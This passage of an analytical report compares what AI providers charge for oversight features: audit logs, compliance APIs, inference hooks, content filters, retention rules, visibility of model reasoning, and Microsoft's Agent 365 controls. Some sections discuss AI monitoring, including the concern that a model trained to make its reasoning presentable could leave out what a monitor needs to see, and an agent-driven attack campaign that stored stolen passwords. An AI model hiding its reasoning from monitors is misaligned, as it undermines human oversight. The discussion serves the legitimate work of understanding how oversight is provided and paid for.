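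OpenAI seems to have added SSO to its cheaper plan in 2025, before renaming the plan from Team to ChatGPT Business that August. SSO carries no separate fee, according to OpenAI's *SSO for ChatGPT Business*, which lists the plan at $30 per user per month. OpenAI now charges $25, or $20 with annual payment, so the price fell after SSO was added. Competition probably contributed more to the drop than SSO did, but this is another case in which a plan stayed cheap after the provider included SSO.

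In November and December 2026 the two companies' plans for organisations compared as follows:

| | ChatGPT Business | ChatGPT Enterprise | Claude Team | Claude Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sign-on | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SCIM | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Role-based access | Fixed roles only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Audit logs | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compliance API | No | Yes | No | Yes |
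| Custom data retention | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No training on customer data by default | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Role-based access lets administrators give different groups of staff different permissions. ChatGPT Business has a few preset roles, such as owner and member, but TechTarget's *What is ChatGPT Enterprise?* lists fuller role-based access under Enterprise, along with SCIM and custom retention.

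ChatGPT Business can automatically create accounts for people who sign in with a company email address, according to OpenAI's *Setting up single sign-on (SSO) for ChatGPT Business*. Because the plan lacks SCIM, an administrator has to remove accounts by hand. OpenAI therefore automates the step that adds paid seats but not the one that protects the company when staff leave. A firm that requires SSO can still lock out a former employee by disabling their central account, which covers most of the risk.

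Personal accounts are harder to deal with. Staff may have signed up for ChatGPT with a work address before their employer bought a plan. If the company has verified its domain, ChatGPT Enterprise requires them to move or delete those accounts, but an administrator on ChatGPT Business can't force them to. Some company data may therefore remain in accounts the company doesn't control.

Anthropic does let administrators of Claude's Team plan control which outside services Claude can connect to, set instructions for the whole organisation and cap spending. Blocking Claude's access to the payment system prevents it from making a mistaken payment, which may well help a small firm more than a list of sign-ins would. The controls missing from the Team plan are mostly those for checking activity afterwards.

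Microsoft 365 Copilot is hard to place in the table because its controls come from the underlying Microsoft subscription. Microsoft announced a price of $30 per user per month in 2023, according to Windows Central. Large companies still typically pay about that much, according to TechTarget's *How does Microsoft 365 Copilot pricing and licensing work?*, while small ones pay between $18 and $21. When it announced the cheaper version, Microsoft promised small businesses "the same powerful functionality". This is close to charging by company size, which in theory gives a seller less reason to remove features from the version for small customers. But Microsoft also varies the security tools according to the underlying subscription.

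Google made a similar change in January 2025. It stopped selling Gemini as an add-on to most Workspace office plans, included Gemini in those plans and raised their prices. As with Copilot, the controls a company had over Gemini then depended largely on its existing office subscription.

### What the records contain

Claude's audit log lists sign-ins, invitations, changes to SSO, file uploads, and the creation and deletion of chats and projects. It also records the IP address and device where possible. It leaves out the contents of chats and supposedly their titles, although Anthropic's list of events includes the new name when someone renames a chat.

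That list has no event for Claude using a tool. Suppose the billing agent in the earlier invented entry had been working inside Claude and emailed the wrong client. The audit log might show that j.ortiz signed in and started a conversation at about the right time, but not that an email was sent. A firm that upgraded only for "audit logs" could find that they lack the records it expected.

The compliance API is much more useful here because it includes the conversations themselves. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*, it also covers sessions in Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's agents for programming and office work, including the content of their tool calls, though this coverage is still in beta. The feed also records when Anthropic staff open a customer's data. The Cyber Safety Review Board wanted cloud companies to give every customer that kind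 of record free, but among Claude's workplace plans only Enterprise provides it.

Anthropic warns administrators that neither the event feed nor transcripts of agent sessions on employees' own machines are recorded while the API is off. A firm that turned it on only after an incident would lack these records of the incident, as the US Commerce Department did in 2023.

Retention settings can create another gap. Claude keeps chats indefinitely unless the customer chooses a limit, which can be as short as 30 days. The compliance API can't return a deleted chat, but events stay in the event feed for six years. An investigator could therefore find a five-year-old record that a conversation took place and have no way to read the conversation.

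OpenAI's arrangement is nearly the reverse. Its compliance platform, available to Enterprise customers and universities, covers conversations as well as events, and nobody can alter the log entries once they are written. But OpenAI keeps the logs for only 30 days, so a customer that wants a longer history has to download them continuously. The spies who read the State Department's email in 2023 had been doing so for about a month before the alert went off, so a customer in that position who relied on a 30-day log would already be losing the first entries.

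ChatGPT Business customers don't get even the 30 days. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business*, owners can't see their staff's private chats by default, and the plan has no self-service export. If a client's file leaks, the owner can check usage statistics and ask people what they did. Employees may prefer this, because the compliance API would let their employer read every conversation. That is a fair objection to giving every firm the most detailed record, but not to a log that shows only who did what and when.

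Copilot records prompts and responses, which companies can search for lawsuits and investigations, according to Microsoft's *Flexible Copilot plans for every organization*. The available controls depend on the underlying plan. Small customers therefore start with a fuller record than Claude Team customers do, but may need to pay extra for the tools that make it useful.

### Anthropic's inference hooks

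Logs and transcripts help only after something has happened. On 5 August 2026, Anthropic launched a beta feature for Enterprise customers, called inference hooks, that can stop a request beforehand. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (2026) describes it mainly as data loss prevention, which means keeping confidential material from leaking.

If an employee pastes a client's tax return into Claude, Anthropic sends the conversation to a security server run by the customer or its security supplier before the model reads it. The server has five seconds to reply "allow" or "deny", unless the customer sets a different limit. If it replies "deny", the employee sees the reason and Anthropic records the refusal in the customer's feed. If it doesn't reply in time, the customer's settings determine whether Claude blocks the request or continues without the check.

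The same check applies to what tools send back to Claude. A newer setting, described in Anthropic's technical documentation, *Inference hooks*, also sends Claude's tool calls to the customer's server before they run. With that setting on, the server could have examined the billing agent's email and stopped it.

The protection has limits. The check runs on Anthropic's servers, so the tax return has already left the customer's systems, and a blocked message on claude.ai stays in the conversation. Anthropic sends only text for inspection, so screenshots go unchecked. Some services that Anthropic hosts, such as security scans of a customer's code, don't go through the hook at all. The check can also disrupt work. Every request includes the whole conversation, so one forbidden paste can block each later message until the employee edits it out or starts a new conversation.

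Google and Microsoft have their own versions. Mint Security, which sells protection for AI agents, cites Google's Model Armor, which screens traffic to Gemini Enterprise, and a Microsoft Purview tool that can block Copilot prompts containing sensitive data. The customer sets the rules for these tools, but the provider supplies the filter. Inference hooks let the customer supply the filter too, so it can apply any test it likes but has to build or buy the server.

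A ten-person firm with no security staff would get little out of these hooks. In versioning terms, they are close to ideal for an expensive plan, because customers without them will rarely miss them. Much of the compliance API is similar. Anthropic's course for administrators states that "a record no one reviews isn't actually a control", and a company needs other software to make good use of the API.

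But that defence doesn't apply to the ordinary audit log. An owner presses a button marked "Export logs" and receives a download link by email. A small firm could go years without using the log and still find it useful if a file went missing.

### What logs cost a ten-person firm

Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?* lists a minimum of 20 seats for an Enterprise plan bought online and 50 for one bought through its sales team. Runbear, which sells workplace AI software, gives the Enterprise price in November 2026 as $20 per seat per month, billed annually, and tl;dv, another software company, gives the same figure. A standard Team seat also costs $20 a month on an annual plan.

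For ten people the yearly bill therefore starts like this:

- Claude Team costs 10 × $20 × 12 = $2,400, with usage included up to the plan's limits.
- Claude Enterprise costs 20 × $20 × 12 = $4,800, with no usage included and ten seats empty.

Usage raises the second figure considerably, because Anthropic charges Enterprise customers for every token (a small unit of text) that its models read or write. tl;dv lists Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's stronger models, at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. If an average exchange with Claude involves reading 5,000 tokens and writing 800, it costs 4.5 cents. An employee who has 20 exchanges a day, 21 working days a month, would add $18.90 a month. Ten such employees would add $2,268 a year, bringing the total to $7,068.

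The firm would then pay nearly three times the Team price, or about $39 more per employee per month. The earlier estimate for storing fifty busy employees' logs at WorkOS's list price was $2 per employee, but the $39 also buys SCIM, the compliance API and the hooks. Agents that work for hours would make the usage bill much higher. The firm would also lose the credits, worth up to $500 a month, that Team customers can spend on Anthropic's service for developers.

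A small firm pays extra for seats only because it falls below the seat minimum. CISA heard complaints about similar minimums for SSO. Enterprise would still cost more without the minimum. A 20-person firm would pay $4,800 in seat fees on either plan, but with the same usage habits it would owe another $4,536 in usage fees on Enterprise, roughly doubling its bill. Runbear says that until late 2025, Enterprise seats cost more and came with discounted usage. Customers could then see the extra charge in the seat price, but now they have to estimate their usage to work it out.

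That estimate can also overstate the gap. An employee who rarely uses Claude costs almost nothing beyond the seat, and heavy users on Team may hit its limits and have to pay more. The gap is largest for people who use Claude steadily but stay within the Team allowance, as many office workers probably do.

The same calculation isn't possible for ChatGPT Enterprise, because its price depends on the agreement. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Enterprise?* says customers have to contact the company's sales team. Ten standard seats on ChatGPT Business cost $2,400 a year, the same as on Claude Team.

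Microsoft's Business Standard plan with Copilot costs $23.50 per user per month, or $2,820 a year for ten people. Business Premium with Copilot costs $32, and Premium customers can add the Purview Suite, which has auditing, searches for legal cases and data loss prevention, for another $10. The total is then $42 per user per month, or $5,040 a year for ten people. Microsoft has offered Copilot buyers the suite at half price, which lowers the total to $37, or $4,440 a year. The Copilot prices are promotional and apply only to the first year, for purchases up to 31 December 2026.

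Microsoft's step up costs $13.50 per person per month with the discount, about a third of the figure for Claude. It also adds more advanced identity management. Both Microsoft plans include Word, Excel and email, which Claude's don't. Microsoft charges extra for use of Copilot's more advanced agents, and Anthropic does so for all use of Claude Enterprise. The products are too different to compare their value by total price. But a firm with ten employees can buy Microsoft's oversight tools for just those ten, partly as an add-on, while Anthropic would also charge it for ten unused seats.

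Some small firms will have to pay the $7,000 to use Claude at all. An investment adviser with a dozen staff, for example, may be legally required to keep records of business communications, and Anthropic's list of compliance partners includes a company that archives Claude conversations for such firms. A design studio of the same size will take the Team plan and go without the extra controls.

### What everyone gets free, and why

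Consumers don't get audit logs, but they do get protections that cost the provider more. The classifiers that screen for weapons requests cover free users as well as banks. OpenAI's monitoring of tool-using work on Astra also covers both, although the company calls its computing cost significant. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 at no charge. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off features such as voice and memory, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of serious distress.

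Account security is mostly free too. Individuals can protect a ChatGPT account with two-factor authentication. Claude users can sign in through Google or Apple, or with a link sent by email, so their security depends largely on how well that Google, Apple or email account is protected.

Privacy is the exception. Anthropic may train its models on consumers' chats unless they opt out, even on its most expensive individual plan. Team and Enterprise customers are opted out by default, so a person who pays for Claude Ultra has weaker default privacy than a company with a few $20 Team seats. Price can't explain this difference. Companies wouldn't put clients' documents into a service that trained on them by default, while most individuals never look at the setting, and their conversations are valuable to Anthropic.

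Supply cost doesn't explain the rest of the pattern either. Logs are cheap to supply and monitoring is expensive, yet providers charge for logs and include monitoring for free. SSO and SCIM are a clearer example. WorkOS charges software companies the same $125 a month for each, but OpenAI and Anthropic include only SSO in their cheaper plans. A two-person ChatGPT Business workspace brings in $50 a month, less than half the list price of one SSO connection. OpenAI surely doesn't pay list price, but it has evidently decided to offer SSO to small customers whether or not each of them covers the cost.

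Willingness to pay is a much better explanation for the pricing of the business features. SCIM, which automates adding and removing user accounts, is worth far more to a firm that hires two hundred people a year than to one that hires two. The compliance API appeals most to the regulated industries that OpenAI named at launch. Single sign-on (SSO) also used to distinguish customers willing to pay more, until small firms began to expect it too.

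However, Anthropic and OpenAI now both limit the size of their cheaper plans. Claude Team stops at 150 seats, and since 24 August 2026 OpenAI has capped new ChatGPT Business subscriptions at 200. A company with a thousand staff can't choose the cheaper plan even if it includes logs. The theory of versioning implies that a seller that can already keep large customers out of the small plan has less reason to make that plan worse. But a private bank with 90 employees may value its logs more than a retailer with 900, and it is small enough for the Team plan. Leaving logs out of that plan still pushes such customers towards Enterprise, so both companies have some reason to keep the gap in features as well as the caps.

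Reputation best explains the free protections. If ChatGPT helps somebody make a poison or encourages a teenager to harm himself, OpenAI faces the bad press and the lawsuits. OpenAI announced its parental controls within days of being sued by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Some parents would surely have paid for the alerts, but charging for them would have been indefensible. By contrast, if a former employee of a small accountancy firm logs in and copies client files, people will blame the firm for not closing the account.

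On this reading, providers charge for protection against failures that the public would blame on the customer, and pay for it themselves when the public would blame them. Agents make that distinction less clear. If Claude emails the wrong client, both the client and the firm may well blame Anthropic, and a firm on the Team plan would have no log showing whether a person or the model made the mistake. Such disputes would make customers without logs more expensive to serve, which is what changed the seller's mind in the invented price list.

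## Filters, monitoring and records for developers, 2022 to 2026

Claude's Team plan has no audit log, but a firm that builds its own application on the same model can record every message without buying an expensive plan. The firm reaches the model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another, so every request and answer passes through the firm's own software. Developers pay by use, with no minimum number of seats. Filtering is the main safety feature they pay extra for. The full text of a model's reasoning and an exemption from the provider's own record-keeping are harder to buy at any listed price.

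### How a guardrail works

A guardrail is a filter that checks what goes into or comes out of a model and can block it. For example, when a customer sends a message to an insurer's chatbot, the guardrail scores it for problems such as threats or attempts to manipulate the model. If a score is above the insurer's limit, the customer gets a stock reply. Otherwise the model writes an answer, and the guardrail checks that too before the customer sees it. The second check is useful because a harmless question can still get a bad answer, such as one containing another policyholder's address.

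A guardrail on Amazon Bedrock combines several policies, which developers can configure for both prompts and responses. They include filters for hateful or violent content, banned words and personal data, as well as "denied topics", which the insurer could use to stop its chatbot from giving investment advice. OpenAI leaves more to the developer. Its moderation service returns a score for each category of harm, and the developer chooses how their software responds. Developers can get the scores in the same request as the model's answer, but only after the model has run.

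A developer who doesn't buy a guardrail still gets the provider's own safeguards, such as the classifiers for weapons requests. The optional filters mostly deal with failures that would embarrass the insurer more than the company that made the model.

### The bill for a million messages

If an application receives a million 800-character messages a month and answers each with 1,600 characters, the model reads about 200 million tokens and writes about 400 million, at about four characters per token. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* lists a promotional launch price for Claude Sonnet 5 of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, so the model costs $4,400 a month, $400 for reading and $4,000 for writing.

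Bedrock's content filters cost $0.15 per 1,000 text units, a price that Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Is Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* still listed in May 2026. A unit holds up to 1,000 characters, so a message within that limit uses one unit and a reply of 1,001 to 2,000 characters uses two. Microsoft counts text the same way for its separate filtering service, Azure AI Content Safety, which costs $0.38 per 1,000 units according to Turbo360's guide to Azure costs. Google charges $0.10 per million tokens after the first two million each month, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor*.

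The table keeps the model's cost at $4,400 and changes only the filter:

| Filter | Checking messages | Checking replies | Both | Share of total bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | $0 | $0 | $0 | 0% |
| Google Model Armor | $20 | $40 | $60 | 1% |
| Bedrock content filters | $150 | $300 | $450 | 9% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | $380 | $760 | $1,140 | 21% |

Adding Bedrock's denied topics, which cost the same as its content filters, would raise the cost from $450 to $900, or 17% of the total. A developer could save money by checking only the incoming messages, for $150. That would leave the model's mistakes unchecked, some of which hurt people who have no say in the developer's budget.

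The share also depends heavily on the model. In August 2026, Bedrock's prices for reading text ran from $0.035 per million tokens for Amazon's Nova Micro to $10 for Claude Fable 5, according to CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud spending. Reading the million messages would cost $7 with Nova Micro and $2,000 with Fable 5, but checking them would cost $150 with either model. A guardrail can therefore cost many times more than a cheap model, though it adds little to the bill for an expensive one. Gemini 3.8 Flash would cost $1,650 for this traffic at Google Cloud's introductory price, which lasts until the end of 2026. The price then doubles, which will cut the Model Armor filter's share of the bill from 3.5% to 1.8%.

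Real applications usually also send instructions and earlier messages to the model. If these added 1,000 tokens to each request, the Sonnet bill would rise to $6,400. Filtering would still cost $450 if the developer checked only the new text, or less than 7% of the total.

This kind of pricing suits small developers. Checking 10,000 messages a month on Bedrock would cost $4.50, and Azure's free allowance of 5,000 text records would cover about 1,700 exchanges of this length. By contrast, a ten-person firm that wants logs from Claude Enterprise has to pay for twenty seats.

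A developer can also download an open-weight safety model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, and pay for computing instead of a fee per check. If a suitable processor rents for $1 an hour, running it all month costs about $730, regardless of the number of messages. Bedrock charges $450 for a million messages, so running the model becomes cheaper at around 1.6 million messages a month, assuming one processor can keep up. The text also stays on machines the developer controls. But the developer has to install the model and replace it when a better one comes out, whereas AWS updates Bedrock's guardrails automatically.

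### Why filters got cheaper

Bedrock's filters used to cost much more. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced cuts of 80% for content filters and 85% for denied topics, which implies earlier prices of $0.75 and $1.00 per 1,000 units. At those prices, running both on the million messages and their replies would have cost $5,250, more than the $4,400 for the model. Microsoft's filter also launched at $0.75 per 1,000 records (Zarfati, *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety*, 2023), about twice its current price.

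OpenAI had offered developers free moderation since 2022. In September 2024, about eleven weeks before AWS's price cut, it released a more accurate model that could also check images, and announced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that this would be free too. The timing suggests that competition contributed to AWS's cut, though cheaper computing could explain it just as well.

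OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) attributes the free, rate-limited service to a commitment to making the AI ecosystem safer. OpenAI also has a commercial reason, because it earns its money from the model and an abusive chatbot built on that model is bad publicity. AWS's guardrails, by contrast, also work with models from outside Bedrock, including OpenAI's and Google's, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing*. When developers use them that way, the guardrails may be the only thing AWS gets paid for.

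An intermediary may charge for a service that the original provider offers free. LLM Gateway, which routes developers' requests to other companies' models, began charging $0.00001 per moderation request in August 2026. LLM Gateway's *Moderations Pricing From August 7* explains that the company still has to route and log every check. For the application above, two million checks would cost $20.

Price is a poor guide to how well a filter works. In June 2025, AWS added a Standard tier that handles typing errors better and supports up to 60 languages (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics*, 2025). The older tier is still on AWS's price list. Two developers could both truthfully say they use Bedrock's content filters, even though one developer's filter might miss much more abuse in a language such as Swahili.

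### Request logs and traces

A request log holds the text sent to the model and the model's answer. A trace adds the steps in between, such as each tool an agent called and what the tool returned. A developer who runs the tools can record nearly all of this. The million exchanges above come to about 2.4 gigabytes of text a month. At 2.3 cents per gigabyte, a common price for ordinary cloud storage, they would cost about six cents a month to keep, though paying someone to read them would cost much more.

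Bedrock writes the log only after the developer turns logging on and supplies the storage. Anthropic has a beta feature that exports traces in OpenTelemetry, a standard format for such records. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that the service the customer chooses holds the data under that service's own rules, so the customer also bears the storage cost.

OpenAI stores more by default. It keeps data from its Responses API, an interface for building applications and agents, for at least 30 days unless the developer turns storage off. It also keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may include prompts, answers and classifier results, for up to 30 days. OpenAI uses these logs to enforce its own policies, and a developer who forgot to log an incident may not be able to get them.

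Agents that run on the provider's machines are different, because the developer's software doesn't handle every step. Anthropic keeps transcripts of its hosted Managed Agents until the customer deletes them. In this respect, a developer with one hosted agent gets a fuller record than a 100-person firm on Claude's Team plan.

### The model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers mostly can't log the original text. Anthropic returns at most a summary, and on many models it returns even that only if the developer asks. It charges the same with or without the summary. If Sonnet 5 wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning for each of the million messages, that would add $10,000 a month to the developer's bill.

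Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning to any developer. Claude 4 returned summaries instead, and Anthropic told the "rare" customers who needed the full text to contact its sales team. AWS's *Extended thinking* directed Bedrock customers with the same need to their account team. Neither company listed a price. Anthropic's current documentation says that developers never see the raw reasoning.

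Providers have given both safety and commercial reasons for not showing customers a model's full reasoning. CometAPI, which resells access to models, describes Claude's summaries as a compromise between making the reasoning understandable and reducing the risk of misuse. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it cited competitive advantage, because rivals could train their own models on any reasoning they could see. OpenAI also wanted to monitor the reasoning. If customers could read all of it, OpenAI would be under pressure to train the model to make its reasoning presentable, and the model might learn to leave out what a monitor most needs to see.

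That is a serious argument, but the provider still has an oversight tool that its customers lack. If the billing agent emailed the wrong client, the raw text might show whether it misread the address or ignored an instruction. A different model writes Claude's summaries, and it could leave out that detail. Still, a model's stated reasoning doesn't always accurately explain why it acted, and I expect a full record of tool calls to be more useful for most investigations.

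### Zero retention for approved customers

Some developers want less oversight from the provider. Under zero data retention, the provider doesn't store prompts or answers after it responds. Customers need OpenAI's approval for this option and for Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps their text out of the abuse logs but lets other features store it. Approved customers become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies.

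Anthropic also requires approval for zero retention, and it keeps its safety classifiers' results even for customers who have it. It may keep flagged conversations for up to two years. Ordinary subscribers can't get zero retention. OpenAI has never offered it on its consumer plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

The privacy case against providers storing conversations is strongest for organisations that hold other people's confidential information. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many of the company's customers work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. A customer that lets another company store such data may also have to notify its own clients and rewrite contracts. Storing conversations also creates a risk that someone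 will steal them from the provider.

The safety case is that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. A filter that judges each request alone may pass a series of harmless-looking questions that would reveal preparations for an attack if compared. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, gives an example from Anthropic's threat report of September 2026. An operation against about fifty organisations used an AI agent that handed tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions. Well-behaved customers are at risk too, because a thief may be using their account.

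On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days' data retention for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time, even for customers who had zero retention on older models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says no employee can read the stored text by default, and reviewers can open it only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it. Before customers can use certain models on Bedrock, AWS makes them choose a setting that lets it share data with the model's provider, although Anthropic says data retained there stays within AWS.

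Anthropic had expected its data retention rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to a risk report quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. In August OpenAI said it would keep offering zero retention, with a new system called Private Safety Processing. Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, less than three months after its rule took effect, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

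Both systems let the customer keep the text in its own cloud storage, and both use automated software to look for patterns across requests without letting the provider's staff read them. Anthropic charges nothing for its version, but customers who use their own storage pay their cloud company for it. Anthropic says that its flags go directly to the customer, whose staff take over from there. OpenAI also receives the type and severity of the suspected misuse, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), and can use them to decide whether to act. This seems safer when the customer is responsible for the misuse, because that customer won't act on a flag the way a bank presumably would if a password were stolen.

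Until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready for them, Anthropic's *Covered Models* lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention for their internal applications. Filters still check these customers' individual requests, but Anthropic has given up the stored history that it had said it needed to detect larger attacks. Commercial pressure has therefore weakened a provider-side safeguard, at least for a few months. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in November.

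Providers have good reason to require approval for zero retention instead of selling it to anyone. Offering it to everyone at a fixed price would attract people who wanted to hide what they were doing, much as trust certificates attracted dubious websites. Providers check a customer's identity before granting approval because they will see less of what the customer does afterwards.

Small customers are at a disadvantage because big companies are easier to check and more worthwhile to negotiate with. The June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. A two-person clinic may hold records as sensitive as a hospital's. It may be able to accept Anthropic's standard health-data agreement online, but it has to contact the sales team to ask for zero retention. Storing a month of its conversations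 would cost pennies, so getting approved and managing its own encryption keys would probably be harder than paying for storage.

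## Software for controlling AI agents, 2025 and 2026

A developer who builds an agent can record nearly everything it does, but large companies lack a complete list of their agents because many departments build or buy them on different services. Microsoft's Agent 365 software finds a company's agents, limits what they can do and monitors them for problems. Microsoft announced it in November 2025 and put it on general sale on 1 May 2026 for $15 per user per month. It is also included in Microsoft 365 E7, a $99 suite that went on sale the same day.

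Audit logs and SCIM usually come with a more expensive plan, so buyers can't see what these features cost on their own. Microsoft's Agent 365 is one of the few oversight products with its own price, and Microsoft also sells many of the agents that the product oversees.

### An inventory for everyone, prevention for licence holders

Microsoft's licensing FAQ divides the features roughly as follows:

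| Purpose | Included with a Microsoft cloud subscription | Requires an Agent 365 licence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing which agents exist | An identity for each agent, a registry, basic usage data | A map of how agents connect, a sync with other companies' platforms, advanced usage data |
| Managing them | Approving, blocking, deleting and reassigning agents | Automatic lifecycle rules, control over which tools an agent can use |
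| Protecting data and systems | Finding and blocking unapproved agents on staff computers | Data loss prevention, rules on when an agent may log in, threat detection |

Microsoft gives every customer an inventory of their agents and a way to block them, but charges for most of the features that prevent mistakes. Suppose the billing agent from the earlier example runs on Microsoft's platform and emails the wrong client. With the included features, an administrator can look up who owns the agent and block it. With a paid licence, the company could have stopped the agent from using email, or data loss prevention might have caught the client's record before it was sent.

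Claude's Team plan lets administrators choose which outside services Claude can connect to, so limits on an agent's tools evidently don't have to be a premium feature.

Some of the "included" features also depend on other purchases. A footnote in Microsoft's *Modern Work Plan Comparison Enterprise* (2026) says that finding and blocking unapproved agents on staff computers comes with the E5 and E7 suites. Digital Matters' *Microsoft Ignite 2026 for Small Organizations* (2026) lists the discovery feature as requiring Defender for Endpoint Plan 2, a security product. A customer with a basic subscription probably has neither feature, despite the FAQ. Scalzi (2026) warns in *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* that security teams may also need Agent 365 or E7 to monitor agents through Defender XDR, Microsoft's main tool for detecting attacks.

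Microsoft's newest protections also require paid licenses. In October 2026, the company announced a risk score for each agent that updates as the agent works. As the score rises, the software can take away the agent's ability to change anything, then require human approval for important steps, then shut the agent down. According to Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026), these controls require E7, or Agent 365 plus Defender for Endpoint Plan 2. The risk score entered preview in November.

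### Are the agents' audit logs free?

Microsoft's FAQ lists "audit logs and eDiscovery for agent activity" both as an included feature and as one that requires a licence. (eDiscovery means searching a company's messages and files for evidence, usually for a legal case.) A version written before the launch listed agent audit logs and content search only as included, and Microsoft's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026), from launch day, still listed both as included.

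The best evidence of what changed is another footnote in the plan comparison. According to that footnote, a cloud subscription includes only content search, and customers pay to export what they find or to put it on hold, which protects it from deletion. The most likely explanation is that Microsoft keeps the log for all customers and lets them search it, but charges them to preserve what they find.

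That reading isn't certain. Read literally, "only content search" could exclude the log itself, and the same table marks the feature as available in only about half its columns. Licensing School's *Modern Work Plan Comparison documents* also warns that errors in these comparisons seem to be increasing. A company that plans to rely on the free log would be wise to try searching it before an incident.

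If the likely reading is right, a company on a basic subscription could find out what its billing agent had done but would have to pay extra to preserve the evidence for a lawsuit. Microsoft's standard email customers were much worse off before 2023, because the crucial record didn't exist for them.

### Who can buy it and who has to

Microsoft's pre-launch FAQ said customers could buy Agent 365 without another licence, although some security features would then be limited. By mid-June 2026, Microsoft's product terms required E5, Business Premium (its top plan for small firms) or a package for frontline workers. In July, the terms for education customers in Microsoft's *Agent 365* also accepted the Defender and Purview suites together. Microsoft's latest FAQ confirms that customers on E3, the cheaper enterprise suite, can qualify by adding both, but another answer still says office staff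 must have E5.

In August, Microsoft also removed a licensing option from its documentation for Entra, its identity system. Customers without E5 or E7 could previously get certain protections for agents by combining Agent 365 with cheaper identity licences, according to *Licensing Agent Id*, which compares the old and new text. The new text refers them to Agent 365 and its prerequisites.

Microsoft's explanation is that Agent 365 relies on tools in E5. Without them, Defender can't detect agents on staff computers and Purview can't automatically label sensitive data. But these gaps don't explain why Microsoft refuses to sell Agent 365 to customers willing to accept them, as it had said it would before the launch. Refusing prevents complaints from customers who expected the full product, but it also makes E5 harder to avoid. Customers with signed contracts keep their old terms until renewal.

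Microsoft is also unclear about which users need a licence. Suppose a company has one agent that answers personnel questions for 1,000 employees, using its own account rather than theirs. The latest FAQ says that the owner, sponsor or manager of such an agent needs a licence, which would cost $180 a year. Elsewhere it says that everybody who interacts with an agent using the premium features needs one, which would cost $180,000 a year. Microsoft concedes that its guidance can be "difficult to operationalize".

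In *Microsoft 365 E7 Suite Available*, Miller (2026), an analyst at a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, expects Microsoft to settle such questions in its own favour over time. Miller predicts that companies that use agents widely will eventually face pressure to license E7 for everyone, as happened with E5.

In November 2026, Microsoft gave customers with "qualifying Microsoft 365 subscriptions" access to more usage data without an Agent 365 licence. The free data previously consisted of active users and response counts for agents in Copilot. These customers can now also see sessions, running times and error rates for Microsoft's ready-made agents and those built on its platforms. According to Digital Matters, the announcement doesn't list which subscriptions qualify.

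These figures show how much a company uses its agents, and a sudden rise in errors might prompt someone to investigate. They don't show, for example, that an agent emailed the wrong client. They may also help Microsoft sell licences, since a manager who discovers 400 busy agents is more likely to want controls for them. Microsoft says a separate report on active users, released in August, can help organisations review their licensing.

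### The bill for a thousand users

Agent 365 costs $15 per user per month, or $180,000 a year for 1,000 users. It requires E5, which has cost $60 per user per month since July. E3 costs $39, so a company that moved all 1,000 people up from E3 would pay another $252,000 a year. The upgrade would cost more than the agent controls, although E5 also includes many other security tools.

E7 combines E5 with Agent 365, Microsoft 365 Copilot and the Entra Suite, a set of extra identity and network tools. Miller calculates that it costs $15 a month less than buying E5 and the three additions separately, which is exactly the price of Agent 365. At list prices, the options for a company already on E5 look like this:

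| Added to E5 | Per user per month | 1,000 users per year |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 365 | $15 | $180,000 |
| Copilot | $30 | $360,000 |
| Copilot and Agent 365 | $45 | $540,000 |
| Upgrade to E7 | $39 | $468,000 |

A company that wants all three additions in effect gets Agent 365 free. If it wants only Copilot and Agent 365, E7 is $6 cheaper than buying the two separately and includes the Entra Suite. A company that already pays for E5 and Copilot would pay $15 to add Agent 365 alone, but $9 to move to E7.

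E7 is not a bargain for employees who don't need Copilot. If only 200 of 1,000 employees would use Copilot, licensing E7 for everyone would cost $468,000 a year more than E5. Adding Agent 365 for everyone and Copilot for the 200 to E5 would cost $252,000 more. Miller therefore recommends starting E7 with a small group of heavy users. Large customers negotiate discounts, so their bills may be quite different.

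Small firms also face having to buy several products. A firm with ten people on Business Premium would pay $1,800 a year for Agent 365, which is less than the extra cost of choosing Claude Enterprise over Claude Team. But Microsoft says the firm also needs the small-business versions of the Defender and Purview suites to unlock Agent 365's functions, though neither is a formal prerequisite. The Purview Suite alone would add $1,200 a year at its usual price.

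### What rival providers include

Other companies that sell agents give customers some controls and charge for others:

| Company | Included | Charged for or limited to a higher plan |
|---|---|---|
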